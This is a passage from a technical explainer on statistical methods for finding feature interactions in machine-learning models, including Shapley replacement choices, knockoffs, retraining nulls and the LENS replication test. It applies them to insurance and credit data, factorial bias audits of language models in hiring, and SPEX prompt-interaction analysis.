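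| Features held at their actual values | Overall replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1.9 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1.9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction score | 0 | −1.8 |

Under conditional replacement, fixing x₁ at 1 also raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.9. Each feature then gets credit for most of the other's effect, and the negative score corrects for this double counting. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls this a redundant interaction and distinguishes it from a synergistic one, but a single score can mix the two. Adding a real interaction, x₁x₂, to the model would only change the conditional score for this record from −1.8 to −1.7.

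Overall replacement is easiest to justify when auditing a decision that a model has already made. The model computes its output from the values it receives, so a feature it never uses should get no credit, and an additive model should have no interactions. Overall replacement meets both requirements. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost all uses because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) also objects to giving importance to a feature that the function doesn't use but that is correlated with one it does.

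Overall replacement is also much easier to calculate because it needs only the existing records. Conditional replacement requires a model of how all the features vary together. Chen and colleagues, who ran the loan and gene experiments described earlier, assumed that the features were jointly normal. Even so, the computation required for exact results grew exponentially with the number of features, and their sampling estimates converged more slowly when correlations were stronger.

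The examples of the retired children and the million-dollar errors support conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer it for risk management because overall replacement tests the model where no data exist and can give correlated features implausibly large scores. A bank that wants to know how its model treats realistic customers has little use for predictions about customers unlike any in the data.

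Conditional replacement is most useful in an audit when the developer left out a sensitive attribute. Suppose a lender's score equals x₁, which has a correlation of 0.9 with an excluded attribute, a. For an applicant with both at 1, overall replacement assigns no credit to a. Conditional replacement assigns it 0.45, the average of 0.9 when a comes first and 0 when it comes second. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect a model that depends on an excluded attribute through its correlations with other features. They add that simpler checks, such as measuring those correlations directly, can also detect this dependence.

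The same example shows why conditional replacement is a poor way to screen pairs. The interaction score for x₁ and a is 1 − 1 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9, although the model has only one input. In a search over 1,225 pairs, many of the highest scores could be due to correlation between features. An auditor looking for interactions in a fitted model should normally use overall replacement, then check whether the highest scores persist near real records. An auditor who can write the inputs, such as prompts to a language model, can also vary them independently, but the model will still have been trained on correlated data.

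Sarpong and Commey also describe a compromise that uses overall replacement but excludes unrealistic combinations. Developers can reduce the conflict during training as well. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with the elastic net, a regression method that tends to spread weight across correlated features. Overall replacement then reflected the correlations better, because the model used more of the related genes.

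## Building a valid null for a model that was learned

After scoring every pair in a model and checking the highest scores near real records, an auditor still has to decide which pairs to report. A null distribution can help with that decision if the audit is about how the model learned, but it adds little if the audit is about the model itself.

A deployed model is a fixed function, so the auditor can measure a pair's interaction energy as precisely as necessary by averaging over more rows. Nearly every pair interacts a little, so with enough queries, a test of whether the interaction is exactly zero would reject for almost all of them. It is more useful to measure how large the interaction is. A lender might decide, for example, that an interaction matters only if its typical size is at least 0.05 in log odds, which changes the odds of default by about 5%. The lender has to base that cut-off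 on what it uses the model for, because a significance test can't supply one.

An auditor needs a null when asking whether the algorithm learned the pattern from noise. Interaction energy is an average of squares, so noise in the fit never cancels out and tends to raise it. Gao and Sun show that a pair's expected energy is the energy of the average residual table, taken over all the training samples the model might have had, plus the variance of the table from one sample to the next. Suppose the data contain no interaction and the average table is zero, but each cell varies by about 3 dollars between training runs. The expected energy is then 9, not 0.

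To learn how high the scores get without any interaction, the auditor has to retrain the model on data that have no interactions. Shuffling the outcomes without retraining would not change the scores, because interaction energy depends only on the inputs and the model's predictions.

### Retraining on shuffled data

*Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2016) presents such a test for classifiers. The analyst divides the features into groups, such as {x₁, x₂}, {x₃} and {x₄}, and shuffles each group separately within each outcome class, so x₁ and x₂ stay together while x₃ and x₄ lose their connection to the other features. If the grouping is right, a classifier trained on the shuffled data should predict a fresh test set as well as one trained on the real data. If the shuffle has separated two features that the classifier must use together,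 accuracy falls.

Repeating the shuffle and the training many times gives a p-value, based on how many of the shuffled classifiers match or beat the real one. Henelius's earlier method, GoldenEye, applied the same shuffle to a classifier that was already trained, so it revealed everything the classifier had learned, including noise. The newer test reveals only structure that is in the data and that the classifier can learn.

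Like the explicit test of epistasis, this test can reject because of correlation alone, since its null hypothesis is that the groups are independent within each class. The test can also miss interactions if the classifier is too simple. Henelius and colleagues point out that a naive Bayes classifier will typically give a high p-value for any grouping, because it treats the features as independent whatever the data contain.

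### Why the usual shuffles fail for neural networks

*Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* describes a different problem, which arises when the analyst removes the main effects before retraining. In that study's network, a small subnetwork for each gene reduces the gene's SNPs to one number, and later layers combine these numbers to predict a trait. The researchers then calculate Shapley interaction scores between genes, using each gene's number as a feature.

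They compared three ways of creating data without interactions. Each one leaves the SNPs alone and gives the network new outcomes to learn.

| Outcomes used for retraining | What the new data contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled outcomes | No main effects, no interactions | Null scores far too small |
| Shuffled residuals from a main-effects model | No main effects, no interactions | Null scores far too small |
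| Main-effects predictions plus shuffled residuals | Main effects, no interactions | Null scores about right |

In linear regression, removing the main effects does little harm because the interaction has its own coefficient. In a neural network, the same weights produce the main effects and the interactions, so removing the main effects can completely change the numbers that represent the genes. There may even be nothing left to learn, and the network becomes almost flat. A flat network has tiny interaction scores, while a network that has fitted strong main effects usually contains some accidental interactions. Most pairs in the real network therefore look significant when their scores are compared with those from flat networks, whether or not the genes interact.

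The repair is a version of the residual shuffling described earlier.

1. Train a main-effects network, which has the same subnetwork for each gene but simply adds up the results.
2. Shuffle its residuals among the people and add them back to its predictions.
3. Train the full network on these new outcomes and score every pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to build the null distribution.

The researchers tested this on simulated traits built from the real SNPs of ten genes, with true interactions in six of the 45 gene pairs. With the repaired shuffle, the network found more of the true interactions than regression or boosted trees did, at a similar false-positive rate. With either of the other shuffles, it also flagged most of the pairs that had no interaction. In further simulations with main effects but no interactions, the p-values from the repaired shuffle were spread almost evenly between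 0 and 1, as they should be under a true null.

For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, where shuffled residuals work poorly, an auditor could retrain on outcomes from the parametric bootstrap instead.

The study also applied the repaired test to three cholesterol measures in 424,389 people from the UK Biobank, starting with 65 genes already known to have strong main effects. This choice doesn't bias the test, because the shuffled data keep those effects, but it rules out finding pairs among the remaining genes. The study reported 19 candidate interactions at a false discovery rate of 10%.

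They then looked for the same interactions in a Finnish study of 4,620 people, which was too small to train a network. For each pair, they tested whether the interaction shape learned from the UK data predicted what main effects left unexplained in the Finnish data. Nine of the 19 passed at the 5% level, when about one would be expected to by chance. The nine include one gene pair twice, for LDL cholesterol and for total cholesterol, which is mostly LDL.

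### The cost of refits

Retraining is expensive, and the cost depends heavily on how the analyst corrects for the number of pairs. As with shuffles, a pair's p-value cannot be below 1/(B + 1) after B refits. To keep k of m pairs at a 5% false discovery rate, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure needs p-values no higher than

0.05k/(m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 1,225 pairs, c is about 7.7. Keeping three pairs requires p-values of about 0.000016 or lower, which takes about 63,000 refits. At 7 seconds per refit, Gao and Sun estimate that this would take about five days on one graphics processor. When they tried 100 refits, the lowest possible p-value was about 0.01, and the procedure kept no pairs in any of 440 runs, although most datasets contained true interactions.

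The figure of 63,000 applies only to this way of correcting the p-values. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would need about 8,200 refits, or 16 hours. Comparing every real score with the highest score from each refit, much as the Westfall–Young method does, takes far fewer refits. The p-value then needs no further correction, and 19 refits are enough to reach 0.05. *Gene–gene interaction detection with deep learning* used 50 refits in this way for its simulations. For a stable cut-off, an auditor might prefer 999, which would take about two hours at 7 seconds each.

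The maximum works best with a score that has a similar null distribution for every pair. If a few pairs score much higher by chance, they set the cut-off for all the others and hide weaker interactions.

### Knockoffs as decoys

Knockoff tests avoid refits by adding knockoffs, the correlation-preserving copies described earlier, to the training data. These copies carry no extra information about the outcome, so any interactions the model learns among them are false. If it learns many, it has probably learned a similar number of false interactions among the original features.

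DIAMOND, Chen and colleagues' version, trains one model on both the originals and the copies. With 50 features, the model has 100 inputs, which form 1,225 pairs of originals and 3,675 pairs that include at least one copy, excluding pairs that join a feature to its own copy.

DIAMOND ranks all these pairs by an interaction score and lowers the cut-off as far as the target false discovery rate allows. At each cut-off, it estimates the number of false pairs among the originals as

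(pairs with at least one copy) − 2 × (pairs of two copies).

Suppose 20 pairs of originals pass a cut-off, and so do six pairs that include a copy, one of which joins two copies. The estimate is 6 − (2 × 1) = 4 false pairs out of 20, or 20%. Without the subtraction, the estimate would overstate the errors. Each pair of irrelevant features has three counterparts with copies, since either feature or both can be replaced.

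The decoys are a fair comparison only if pairs of original features that don't interact tend to score no higher than pairs that include a decoy. Many scores fail this condition because they are high for any two features with strong main effects, and decoys have no main effects. DIAMOND therefore predicts each pair's score from the importance of its two features and keeps only the part the prediction doesn't explain. Without this step, the method failed to control the false discovery rate.

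With it, the method stayed within its 20% target on ten simulated functions, using neural networks, tree models and several other model types. Each dataset had 20,000 rows and 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe DIAMOND as conservative because it tended to overestimate its own errors. They also tested p-values from the repaired shuffle, corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, and found that neither correction controlled the false discovery rate. The gene study handled multiple pairs differently, using maximum scores or estimating the rate from all the shuffled scores together.

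These simulations are limited in two ways. All ten functions contain interactions, so the simulations did not test how the method behaves when there are none. The inputs were also independent, which makes a shuffled column a valid knockoff. Chen and colleagues describe shuffled columns as invalid knockoffs and report that DIAMOND still controlled its errors when using them, but this result is little evidence of how the method copes with bad knockoffs when inputs are correlated.

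The choice of model also affected the results on real data. In a study of 442 people with diabetes, three kinds of model pointed to an interaction between body-mass index and blood triglycerides. A transformer model instead pointed to interactions between blood pressure and high-density lipoprotein, and between age and sex.

### Leaving features out

Another approach is to remove features, retrain, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, define a pair's score as

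Δⱼ + Δₖ − Δⱼₖ,

where Δⱼ is the increase in error after retraining without feature j, and Δⱼₖ is the increase after retraining without both features.

For the earlier example f = x₁x₂, with inputs of +1 or −1, the full model has no error. Without x₁, x₂, or both, the best prediction is always 0 and the mean squared error is 1, so the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For the additive function x₁ + x₂, removing one feature raises the mean squared error by 1 and removing both raises it by 2, so the score is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

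Correlation changes the score considerably. If x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, removing one feature from x₁ + x₂ raises the error by only 0.19, because the other nearly replaces it. Removing both raises it by 3.8, so the score is −3.42. Little and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since a strongly negative score identifies two important features that a leave-one-out ranking would miss. But the same effect can hide a real interaction. For x₁x₂ with a correlation of ρ, the score is 1 − 3ρ², which is negative whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.58.

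The method has two versions. The split version trains on half of the rows and calculates the score on each remaining row, which gives an average and a confidence interval. For 50 features, it needs 1,276 models: one with all the features, 50 with one removed, and 1,225 with two removed. The minipatch version trains thousands of small models, each on a random 20% of the rows and 20% of the features. To predict without x₁ and x₂, it averages the predictions of the small models that include neither, so it needs no further training.

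In the split version, these confidence intervals describe the errors of the specific models the analyst trained. Four separately trained models differ slightly by chance, so their true score is rarely exactly zero, even if the two features are irrelevant. With enough test rows, the interval becomes narrow enough to exclude zero. Little and colleagues found that, in large samples, their 90% intervals for a pair with no interaction contained the fitted models' true score at least 90% of the time. This does not mean that the intervals contained zero that often.

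Their simulations also included an outcome with a three-way product, x₁x₂x₃, for which they expected the pair (x₁, x₂) to score near zero. The split version ranked that pair first in about a quarter of the runs, which they attribute to instability from splitting the data. Another explanation is that, with squared error and independent inputs, the score equals the total variance of all terms containing both features, including three-way terms. All three pairs in the product would therefore score equally high, and each would rank first in about a third of the runs.

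### Replication in a second model

Gao and Sun replace the null distribution with a second model. Their method, LENS, divides the rows into three equal parts. The analyst trains a discovery model on one part and a confirmation model on another, using the same algorithm, and keeps the last part for testing. For each pair of features, the analyst computes a table of residuals for each model by removing the main effects, as described earlier. The replication ratio measures how much of the discovery model's table reappears in the confirmation model's. It is the average product of matching cells in the two tables, divided by the discovery table's interaction energy.

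The table below compares the residuals in the earlier example with those of two possible confirmation models. Each entry gives the residuals for x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

| | Discovery model | Same shape, half the size | Same energy, different shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 6.7, −6.7 | 3.3, −3.3 | −13.3, 13.3 |
| x₁ = 2 | 6.7, −6.7 | 3.3, −3.3 | 6.7, −6.7 |
| x₁ = 3 | −13.3, 13.3 | −6.7, 6.7 | 6.7, −6.7 |
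| Replication ratio | | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The last confirmation model has as much interaction energy as the discovery model, but it learned a different pattern, so the original finding does not replicate. The two models share no training rows, so patterns caused by noise in their training data cancel on average when the analyst multiplies the tables.

Systematic errors do not cancel. Suppose two inputs are +1 or −1 and the true function is additive, with x₂ adding or subtracting b. A tree with only three leaves might split on x₂ when x₁ is +1 but not when x₁ is −1. The fitted tree then contains a spurious interaction, (b/2)x₁x₂, and a tree trained on new data will contain it too. Two models can also extrapolate in the same way where correlated inputs leave gaps in the data. In both cases the replication ratio is close to 1, however weak the pattern is.

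LENS therefore requires a minimum strength as well. The reproduced strength is the replication ratio multiplied by the square root of the discovery table's energy. In the half-size example it is 0.5 × 9.4 = 4.7. To pass, it must be significantly greater than each of these amounts:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength in the discovery model
- a quarter of the typical strength over all pairs
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions

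The last requirement matters most when the data contain no interactions. Every pair is then weak, so comparing pairs cannot establish that all of them are negligible. Without the 2% floor, LENS with a neural network kept an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs on purely additive data. Those false pairs typically reproduced only 0.16% of the spread of the predictions. On data with three true interactions, the true pairs reproduced about 24%.

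Comparing the two models also helps prevent false pairs. When Gao and Sun kept the floor but used only one XGBoost model, they got about three false pairs in every additive run. They still got false pairs in every run when they required a pair to pass the floor in both models but did not compare the shapes of the models' tables. A pair was often strong in both models but had a different pattern in each.

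The significance test contributes much less. With thousands of test rows, the standard errors are so small that the floor decides nearly every case. Changing the significance level from 1% to 20% did not change any of the lists on simulated data. The test's error guarantee also covers only the two models, and one confirmation model gives limited information about the algorithm. If the algorithm learned a pattern on half of all training samples, both models would contain it about a quarter of the time, and LENS would report it as replicated. Training several more models would show more reliably how often the algorithm learns the pattern.

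LENS needs only two models for any number of features, and took about four minutes for 1,225 pairs. Its main drawback is that each model trains on only a third of the rows and may miss weaker interactions. LENS also describes what the algorithm learns from those smaller samples, which may differ from what a deployed model learned from the full dataset.

### Error rates on simulated data

Gao and Sun compared LENS with DIAMOND, iLOCO, H² and FAST. For H², they used 100 refits on outcomes simulated from an additive model. Ordinary p-values had kept no pairs, so they fitted a normal curve to the refit scores. FAST ranks possible pair terms for an additive model, and they kept the number of terms that predicted best on held-out data.

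The first two result columns below use additive data with 50 features, so any reported pair is a false positive. With independent inputs, the additive function was sin(x₆) + 0.5x₇² + 0.5x₈. The next two columns add three interactions to that function. The last two use the ten functions from DIAMOND's tests, with 30 features. Every figure is an average over 20 runs per function.

| Method | Runs with a false pair, independent inputs | Runs with a false pair, correlated inputs | Three interactions: share of list false | Three interactions: true pairs found | Ten functions: share of list false | Ten functions: true pairs found |
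|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, XGBoost | 10% | 5% | 1% | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| DIAMOND, XGBoost | 90% | 90% | 18% | 93% | 7% | 31% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 65% | 90% | 14% | 93% | 10% | 29% |
| H² with refits | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 72% | 96% |
| iLOCO, split | 45% | 15% | 98% | 100% | 67% | 60% |
| iLOCO, minipatch | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 30% |
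| FAST | 30% | 60% | 85% | 100% | 51% | 90% |

On the ten functions, these figures agree with those of Chen and colleagues, since DIAMOND's errors are well below its 20% target. It also met the target on the data with three interactions. The conflict appears only on additive data, which Chen and colleagues did not test. When no pair is real, a 20% false discovery rate means returning a false pair in at most one run in five. DIAMOND with XGBoost did so in 90% of runs with 50 features and in 40% with ten. With 50 features, though, its lists averaged only 2.6 pairs.

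Gao and Sun trace most of these errors to main effects. In 96% of the false pairs, both features had main effects, and the fitted model had spread a little of the curvature of those effects over the pair. The copies have no main effects, so they could not produce anything similar.

DIAMOND's published formula also seems to contribute. Standard knockoff methods for single features add 1 to the estimated number of errors, but DIAMOND's formula for pairs does not. If the highest-scoring pair joins two originals, the estimate at that cut-off is 0 errors out of 1, which satisfies any target. Pairs of originals make up a quarter of the candidates, so even ideal knockoffs would give at least one false pair in about a quarter of the runs when nothing interacts. This would help explain why DIAMOND's lists barely changed when Gao and Sun lowered the target from 20% to 5%.

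The iLOCO and H² lists contained far more false pairs. On the data with three interactions, the split version of iLOCO returned an average of 399 pairs and H² returned 74. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features. For iLOCO, they come from chance variation between separately trained models. The minipatch version is also biased. If each small model uses 10 of 50 features, a given feature appears in 20% of all the models but in 20.8% of those that exclude two others. This slightly changes how strongly the average prediction reflects each remaining feature. Training more small models does not reduce the bias, and using 100,000 of them did not shorten the lists.

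The comparison favours LENS in some respects. Gao and Sun developed the method, designed four of the datasets and chose the 2% floor using pilot runs. Those runs used different random seeds, but the floor may still suit these datasets better than others. With a floor of 1%, LENS reported a false pair in about a third of the additive runs with XGBoost and 45% of those with the neural network. The competing methods had no floor, so they could report interactions in the fitted model that were too weak for LENS to keep.

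LENS also missed more than a third of the pairs labelled as true in the ten functions, though many of these are negligible. Among the 64 pairs with a strength of at least 2%, LENS found 91% with XGBoost and all with the neural network, while DIAMOND found 45% to 47%. The 2% threshold matches LENS's own floor, but LENS still did better at a 1% threshold, where it found 76% to 81% of pairs and DIAMOND found 38%.

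The simulated data also had unusually little noise. The ten functions had none, and in the data with three interactions, noise accounted for only about 1% of the outcome's variance. By contrast, the gene study's main simulations had about ten times as much noise as signal. Two models trained on data that noisy would agree much less often, so LENS would probably find fewer of the true pairs.

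## Pair audits of insurance, credit, hiring and language models

Real customer records are much noisier than those simulations, and their true interactions are unknown. Gao and Sun therefore judged LENS, their two-model replication test, by how much the pairs it kept improved predictions for customers whose records were not used in the search.

### French motor insurance

The insurance data cover 678,013 French motor policies with nine rating factors, which form 36 pairs. An XGBoost model predicted the number of claims, and LENS measured interactions in the logarithm of the claim rate. On that scale, a price list without interactions multiplies a base price by one factor for each characteristic. Gao and Sun repeated the analysis on five random splits, each time holding out a fifth of the policies for the final test and using about 180,000 for each of LENS's three parts.

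The strongest pair was vehicle age and brand, and most of its strength came from new cars of a brand coded B12. These cars averaged 0.45 claims a year per policy. Older B12 cars averaged 0.08, and new cars of other brands averaged between 0.10 and 0.19. In the first split, the discovery model's claim rate for new B12 cars was 2.3 times what the main effects of age and brand implied, and the confirmation model's was about 2.0 times.

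A ranking of single features would hide this pattern. B12 makes up 64% of the new cars, so if every policy ran for the same length of time, new cars would average between 0.32 and 0.36 claims a year. New cars would seem risky in general, although no other brand's new cars exceed 0.19 claims a year. An insurer that priced age and brand separately would tend to undercharge owners of new B12 cars and overcharge owners of other new cars. The audit does not show why new B12 cars have so many claims, and to learn that the insurer would have to find out who drives them.

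Strength alone was a poor guide to which pairs would replicate, as four of the pairs show.

| Pair | Average rank by strength | Average share reproduced | Splits in which LENS kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age and brand | 1.0 | 90% | 5 of 5 |
| Vehicle age and region | 4.6 | 10% | 0 of 5 |
| Vehicle power and driver age | 19.6 | 80% | 5 of 5 |
| Brand and fuel type | 20.0 | 99% | 5 of 5 |

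The pair of vehicle age and region ranked among the five strongest in four of the five splits, so an auditor who kept the top five would usually have reported it. But in the first split, the confirmation model reproduced only 3% of the pattern. Both models learned corrections of similar size for new cars in each region, but the corrections did not match. Each model had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region and fitted the chance differences among them. The pair's table never significantly improved predictions for held-out policies.

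Eleven pairs passed in at least four of the five splits. They include all five interactions that the actuaries Schelldorfer and Wüthrich identified and all five that Havrylenko and Heger found with a boosted model. The two lists share only two pairs. The earlier studies used the same rating factors, apparently from the same public dataset, so the agreement is not fully independent confirmation. One of the shared pairs is driver age and bonus-malus level, a score based on past claims. A level of 95 raised the predicted claim rate more for drivers under 36, and less for drivers over 43, than an additive model would allow.

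To measure the pairs' effect on prediction, Gao and Sun fitted an additive model and added one term per pair, using the pattern from the discovery model. The table gives the prediction error on held-out policies as Poisson deviance (lower is better).

| Model | Pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.3128 |
| Additive plus the seven strongest pairs | 7 | 0.3108 |
| Additive plus the pairs LENS kept | 12 on average | 0.3095 |
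| Additive plus all pairs | 36 | 0.3091 |
| XGBoost | | 0.3055 |

The 12 pairs gave 90% of the improvement from all 36 and closed 45% of the gap between the additive model and XGBoost. The improvement is only about 1% of the total error, but most of that error is probably unavoidable because individual accidents depend so much on chance. With this much data, the main benefit of selecting pairs was a shorter model, since the model with all 36 predicted slightly better.

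Selecting pairs improved accuracy when data were scarce. With 20,000 policies per model, XGBoost had a higher error than the additive model (0.3173 against 0.3159). Adding the pairs that LENS kept (6.6 on average) lowered the additive model's error to 0.3132, while adding all 36 lowered it only to 0.3143. Adding the seven strongest pairs instead gave a higher error than adding the LENS pairs. The two lists shared only two pairs on average. Because they were almost the same length, this comparison is fairer than the one in the table, where the LENS list is longer.

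### Two credit datasets

The credit results were much weaker. One dataset, HELOC, contains 10,459 credit applications, and the other, from the UCI repository, contains records of 30,000 credit-card holders. Each has 23 features, which form 253 pairs. The errors below are log losses, which penalize a model for assigning a low probability to the actual outcome.

| Model | HELOC: pairs | HELOC: error | UCI: pairs | UCI: error |
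|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5508 | 0 | 0.4312 |
| Plus the pairs LENS kept | 2.0 | 0.5508 | 5.2 | 0.4303 |
| Plus the ten strongest pairs | 10 | 0.5518 | 10 | 0.4303 |
| Plus the LENS list with no 2% floor | 23.2 | 0.5541 | 35.2 | 0.4318 |
| Plus all pairs | 253 | 0.5915 | 253 | 0.4421 |
| XGBoost | | 0.5633 | | 0.4325 |

XGBoost predicted no better than the additive model on either dataset, so a pair search had little to find. Adding the two pairs LENS selected on HELOC did not change accuracy, and adding the five it selected on UCI improved accuracy slightly in four of the five splits. Longer lists generally made predictions worse, though on UCI the ten strongest pairs did as well as the five from LENS.

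The lists also changed from split to split. Gao and Sun compared them by dividing the number of pairs two lists share by the number of distinct pairs across both. The average was 0.05 for HELOC and 0.21 for UCI. For two lists of five pairs, 0.21 means they share fewer than two. Only one pair, the latest repayment status and a bill amount, was on the list for every UCI split.

Single features were more stable than pairs here. The latest repayment status appeared in 16 of LENS's 26 selections across the UCI splits, with several different partners. An auditor could reasonably report that the algorithm tends to learn an interaction involving repayment status, but could not be confident about most of the partners.

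Small samples may explain part of this instability. Gao and Sun held out the test rows and divided the rest in three, so each HELOC model was trained on only about 2,800 applications. The short lists therefore don't prove that borrowers' risks are additive or that a deployed model treats applicants additively.

### Varying two attributes independently

A borrower's repayment status, bills and payments tend to change together, so records contain few examples of some combinations, but an auditor who can write the inputs can create them. In a two-by-two factorial design, the auditor chooses two attributes, gives each two values, and submits all four combinations with everything else unchanged. For example, a hiring audit can send the same résumé under the names of a White man, a White woman, a Black man and a Black woman. Race and gender may be related to education or occupation in the population,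 but all four résumés list the same qualifications, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the names.

The table shows callback rates for two invented models.

| Candidate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32% | 33% |
| White woman | 30% | 29% |
| Black man | 30% | 29% |
| Black woman | 28% | 29% |

In both models, the average callback rate is 2 percentage points higher for White candidates than for Black candidates, and 2 points higher for men than for women. The interaction is the gender gap among White candidates minus the gender gap among Black candidates. For model A it is (32 − 30) − (30 − 28) = 0, so race and gender have separate effects. For model B it is (33 − 29) − (29 − 29) = 4. The average gaps don't reveal that model B favors White men and treats the other three groups alike.

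An interaction is harder to estimate than either gap. Each gap is the average of two differences, while the interaction is one difference minus the other. If the groups are the same size and equally variable, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a gap, so detecting an interaction as large as a gap takes four times as many résumés.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design to audit language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They started with 6,007 real entry-level job postings and created four sets of candidates for each. Within a set, the candidates had the same education, work history and age, and their names indicated race and gender. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. After dropping incomplete postings, they had 24,024 comparisons of race and 48,048 of gender per model. They tested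 14 models for race gaps and 13 for gender gaps.

| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Male minus female (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, was the only one that significantly favored White or male candidates. The newer models favored Black and female candidates or showed no significant gap. The race and gender gaps were correlated across models, but this correlation between main effects does not show whether any one model treats Black women differently from what its race and gender gaps would predict.

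Gao and colleagues analyze the two gaps separately and do not discuss their interaction. The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are close to zero, but they would also be zero if the model favored White men and Black women equally over the other two groups, as in the earlier example f = x₁x₂ with race and gender as the inputs.

The published counts for GPT-3.5-turbo put only loose limits on the interaction. In the gender comparisons, the model chose only the man 1,750 times and only the woman 827 times. Half of the comparisons used White names and half used Black names, but the counts combine the two. All 1,750 cases could involve White names and all 827 could involve Black names. The gender gap would then be 7.3 points in favor of men among White candidates and 3.4 points in favor of women among Black candidates, an interaction of 10.7 points. If the races were swapped, the interaction would be −10.7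 points. The counts alone allow any value between these limits, though values near the limits are unlikely.

The full data could give a precise answer. The same counts imply a standard error of about 0.2 points for the interaction, so the audit was large enough to detect an interaction of 0.6 points about 80% of the time. The analysis would also need to account for the repeated use of names. Each combination of race and gender has its own list of names, so a few names that happen to get unusually good or bad results from the model would look exactly like an interaction. Gao and colleagues' standard errors allow for the repeated use of a job posting but not of a name.

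Other audits report results for combined groups, which are easy to mistake for interactions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reviews such audits, including one with 42 prompt templates in which Black women received the least advantageous advice. Black women also fare worst under Model A above, although its interaction is zero. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared ratings for six race-gender groups with ratings for the same résumés without names. For a human-resources résumé, one model penalized only Black men, by 1.3 standard deviations, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Even a significant penalty for one group would not establish an interaction, because the penalties for other groups might be nearly as large and just miss the threshold. To establish one, the auditor has to test whether the gap between races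 differs between men and women.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction. The choice between asking for ratings and asking for rankings had effects about as large as those of the demographic attributes. An auditor could make the question format a third factor and check whether the race-gender interaction is similar in each format.

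### Searching a prompt for interactions

A factorial audit requires the auditor to know which two attributes to vary, but in a long prompt, any words or sentences might interact. Masking every pair of words in a 1,000-word text would take 499,500 queries and would still miss interactions among three or more words.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by masking many words at a time. In one example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores but don't show that the words work together as a double negative. Masking "never" changes the predicted sentiment from positive to negative. The scores below are invented for illustration.

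| Words left visible | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 3 |
| "never" only | −1 |
| "fails" only | −3 |
| Neither | 1 |

Let x₁ be +1 if "never" is visible and −1 if it is masked, and let x₂ be the same for "fails". All four scores fit the formula x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The pair has a coefficient of 2, but "fails" alone has a coefficient of 0, so a ranking of single words would miss "fails".

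A longer text has one coefficient for every possible set of words, including sets of three or more. Mathematicians call this collection a Fourier transform. A text with n words has 2ⁿ coefficients, far too many to calculate one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few are large, a property called sparsity, and finds those in four steps.

1. It chooses random but structured masks that combine all the coefficients into 256 sums. Because large coefficients are rare, many sums contain only one.
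2. It repeats the queries after switching selected words from visible to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words. Switching "never" alone reverses the sign of the coefficient for "never" and "fails", but switching both words leaves it unchanged.
3. It uses the pattern of sign changes to identify the words. The switches follow an error-correcting code, the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, so a few wrong signs do no harm.
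4. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums that contain it, which may expose others, and repeats the search.

SPEX uses three sets of sums and can handle about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier methods that list every interaction. For 100 features, it needs roughly 20,000 queries to find interactions of up to five features. The query count grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so 1,000 features would need about 50% more.

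Kang and colleagues checked SPEX's accuracy by masking each text in 10,000 new random ways and measuring the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered coefficients reproduced. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than single-feature methods. They also tested it on questions whose answers depend on several sentences, which human annotators had marked. SPEX recovered more of the marked sentences than other interaction methods, with fewer queries. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was among the three marked sentences.

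Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to diagnose a wrong answer. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the strongest negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

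### Fewer queries, and the evidence on heredity

Querying a large model twenty thousand times to explain one output takes a lot of computation. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, need about a tenth as many queries for the same accuracy. They randomly mask each word with probability one half and record the model's outputs. They then train boosted trees to predict those outputs from the masks, and calculate the Fourier coefficients from the trees without querying the language model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full trees.

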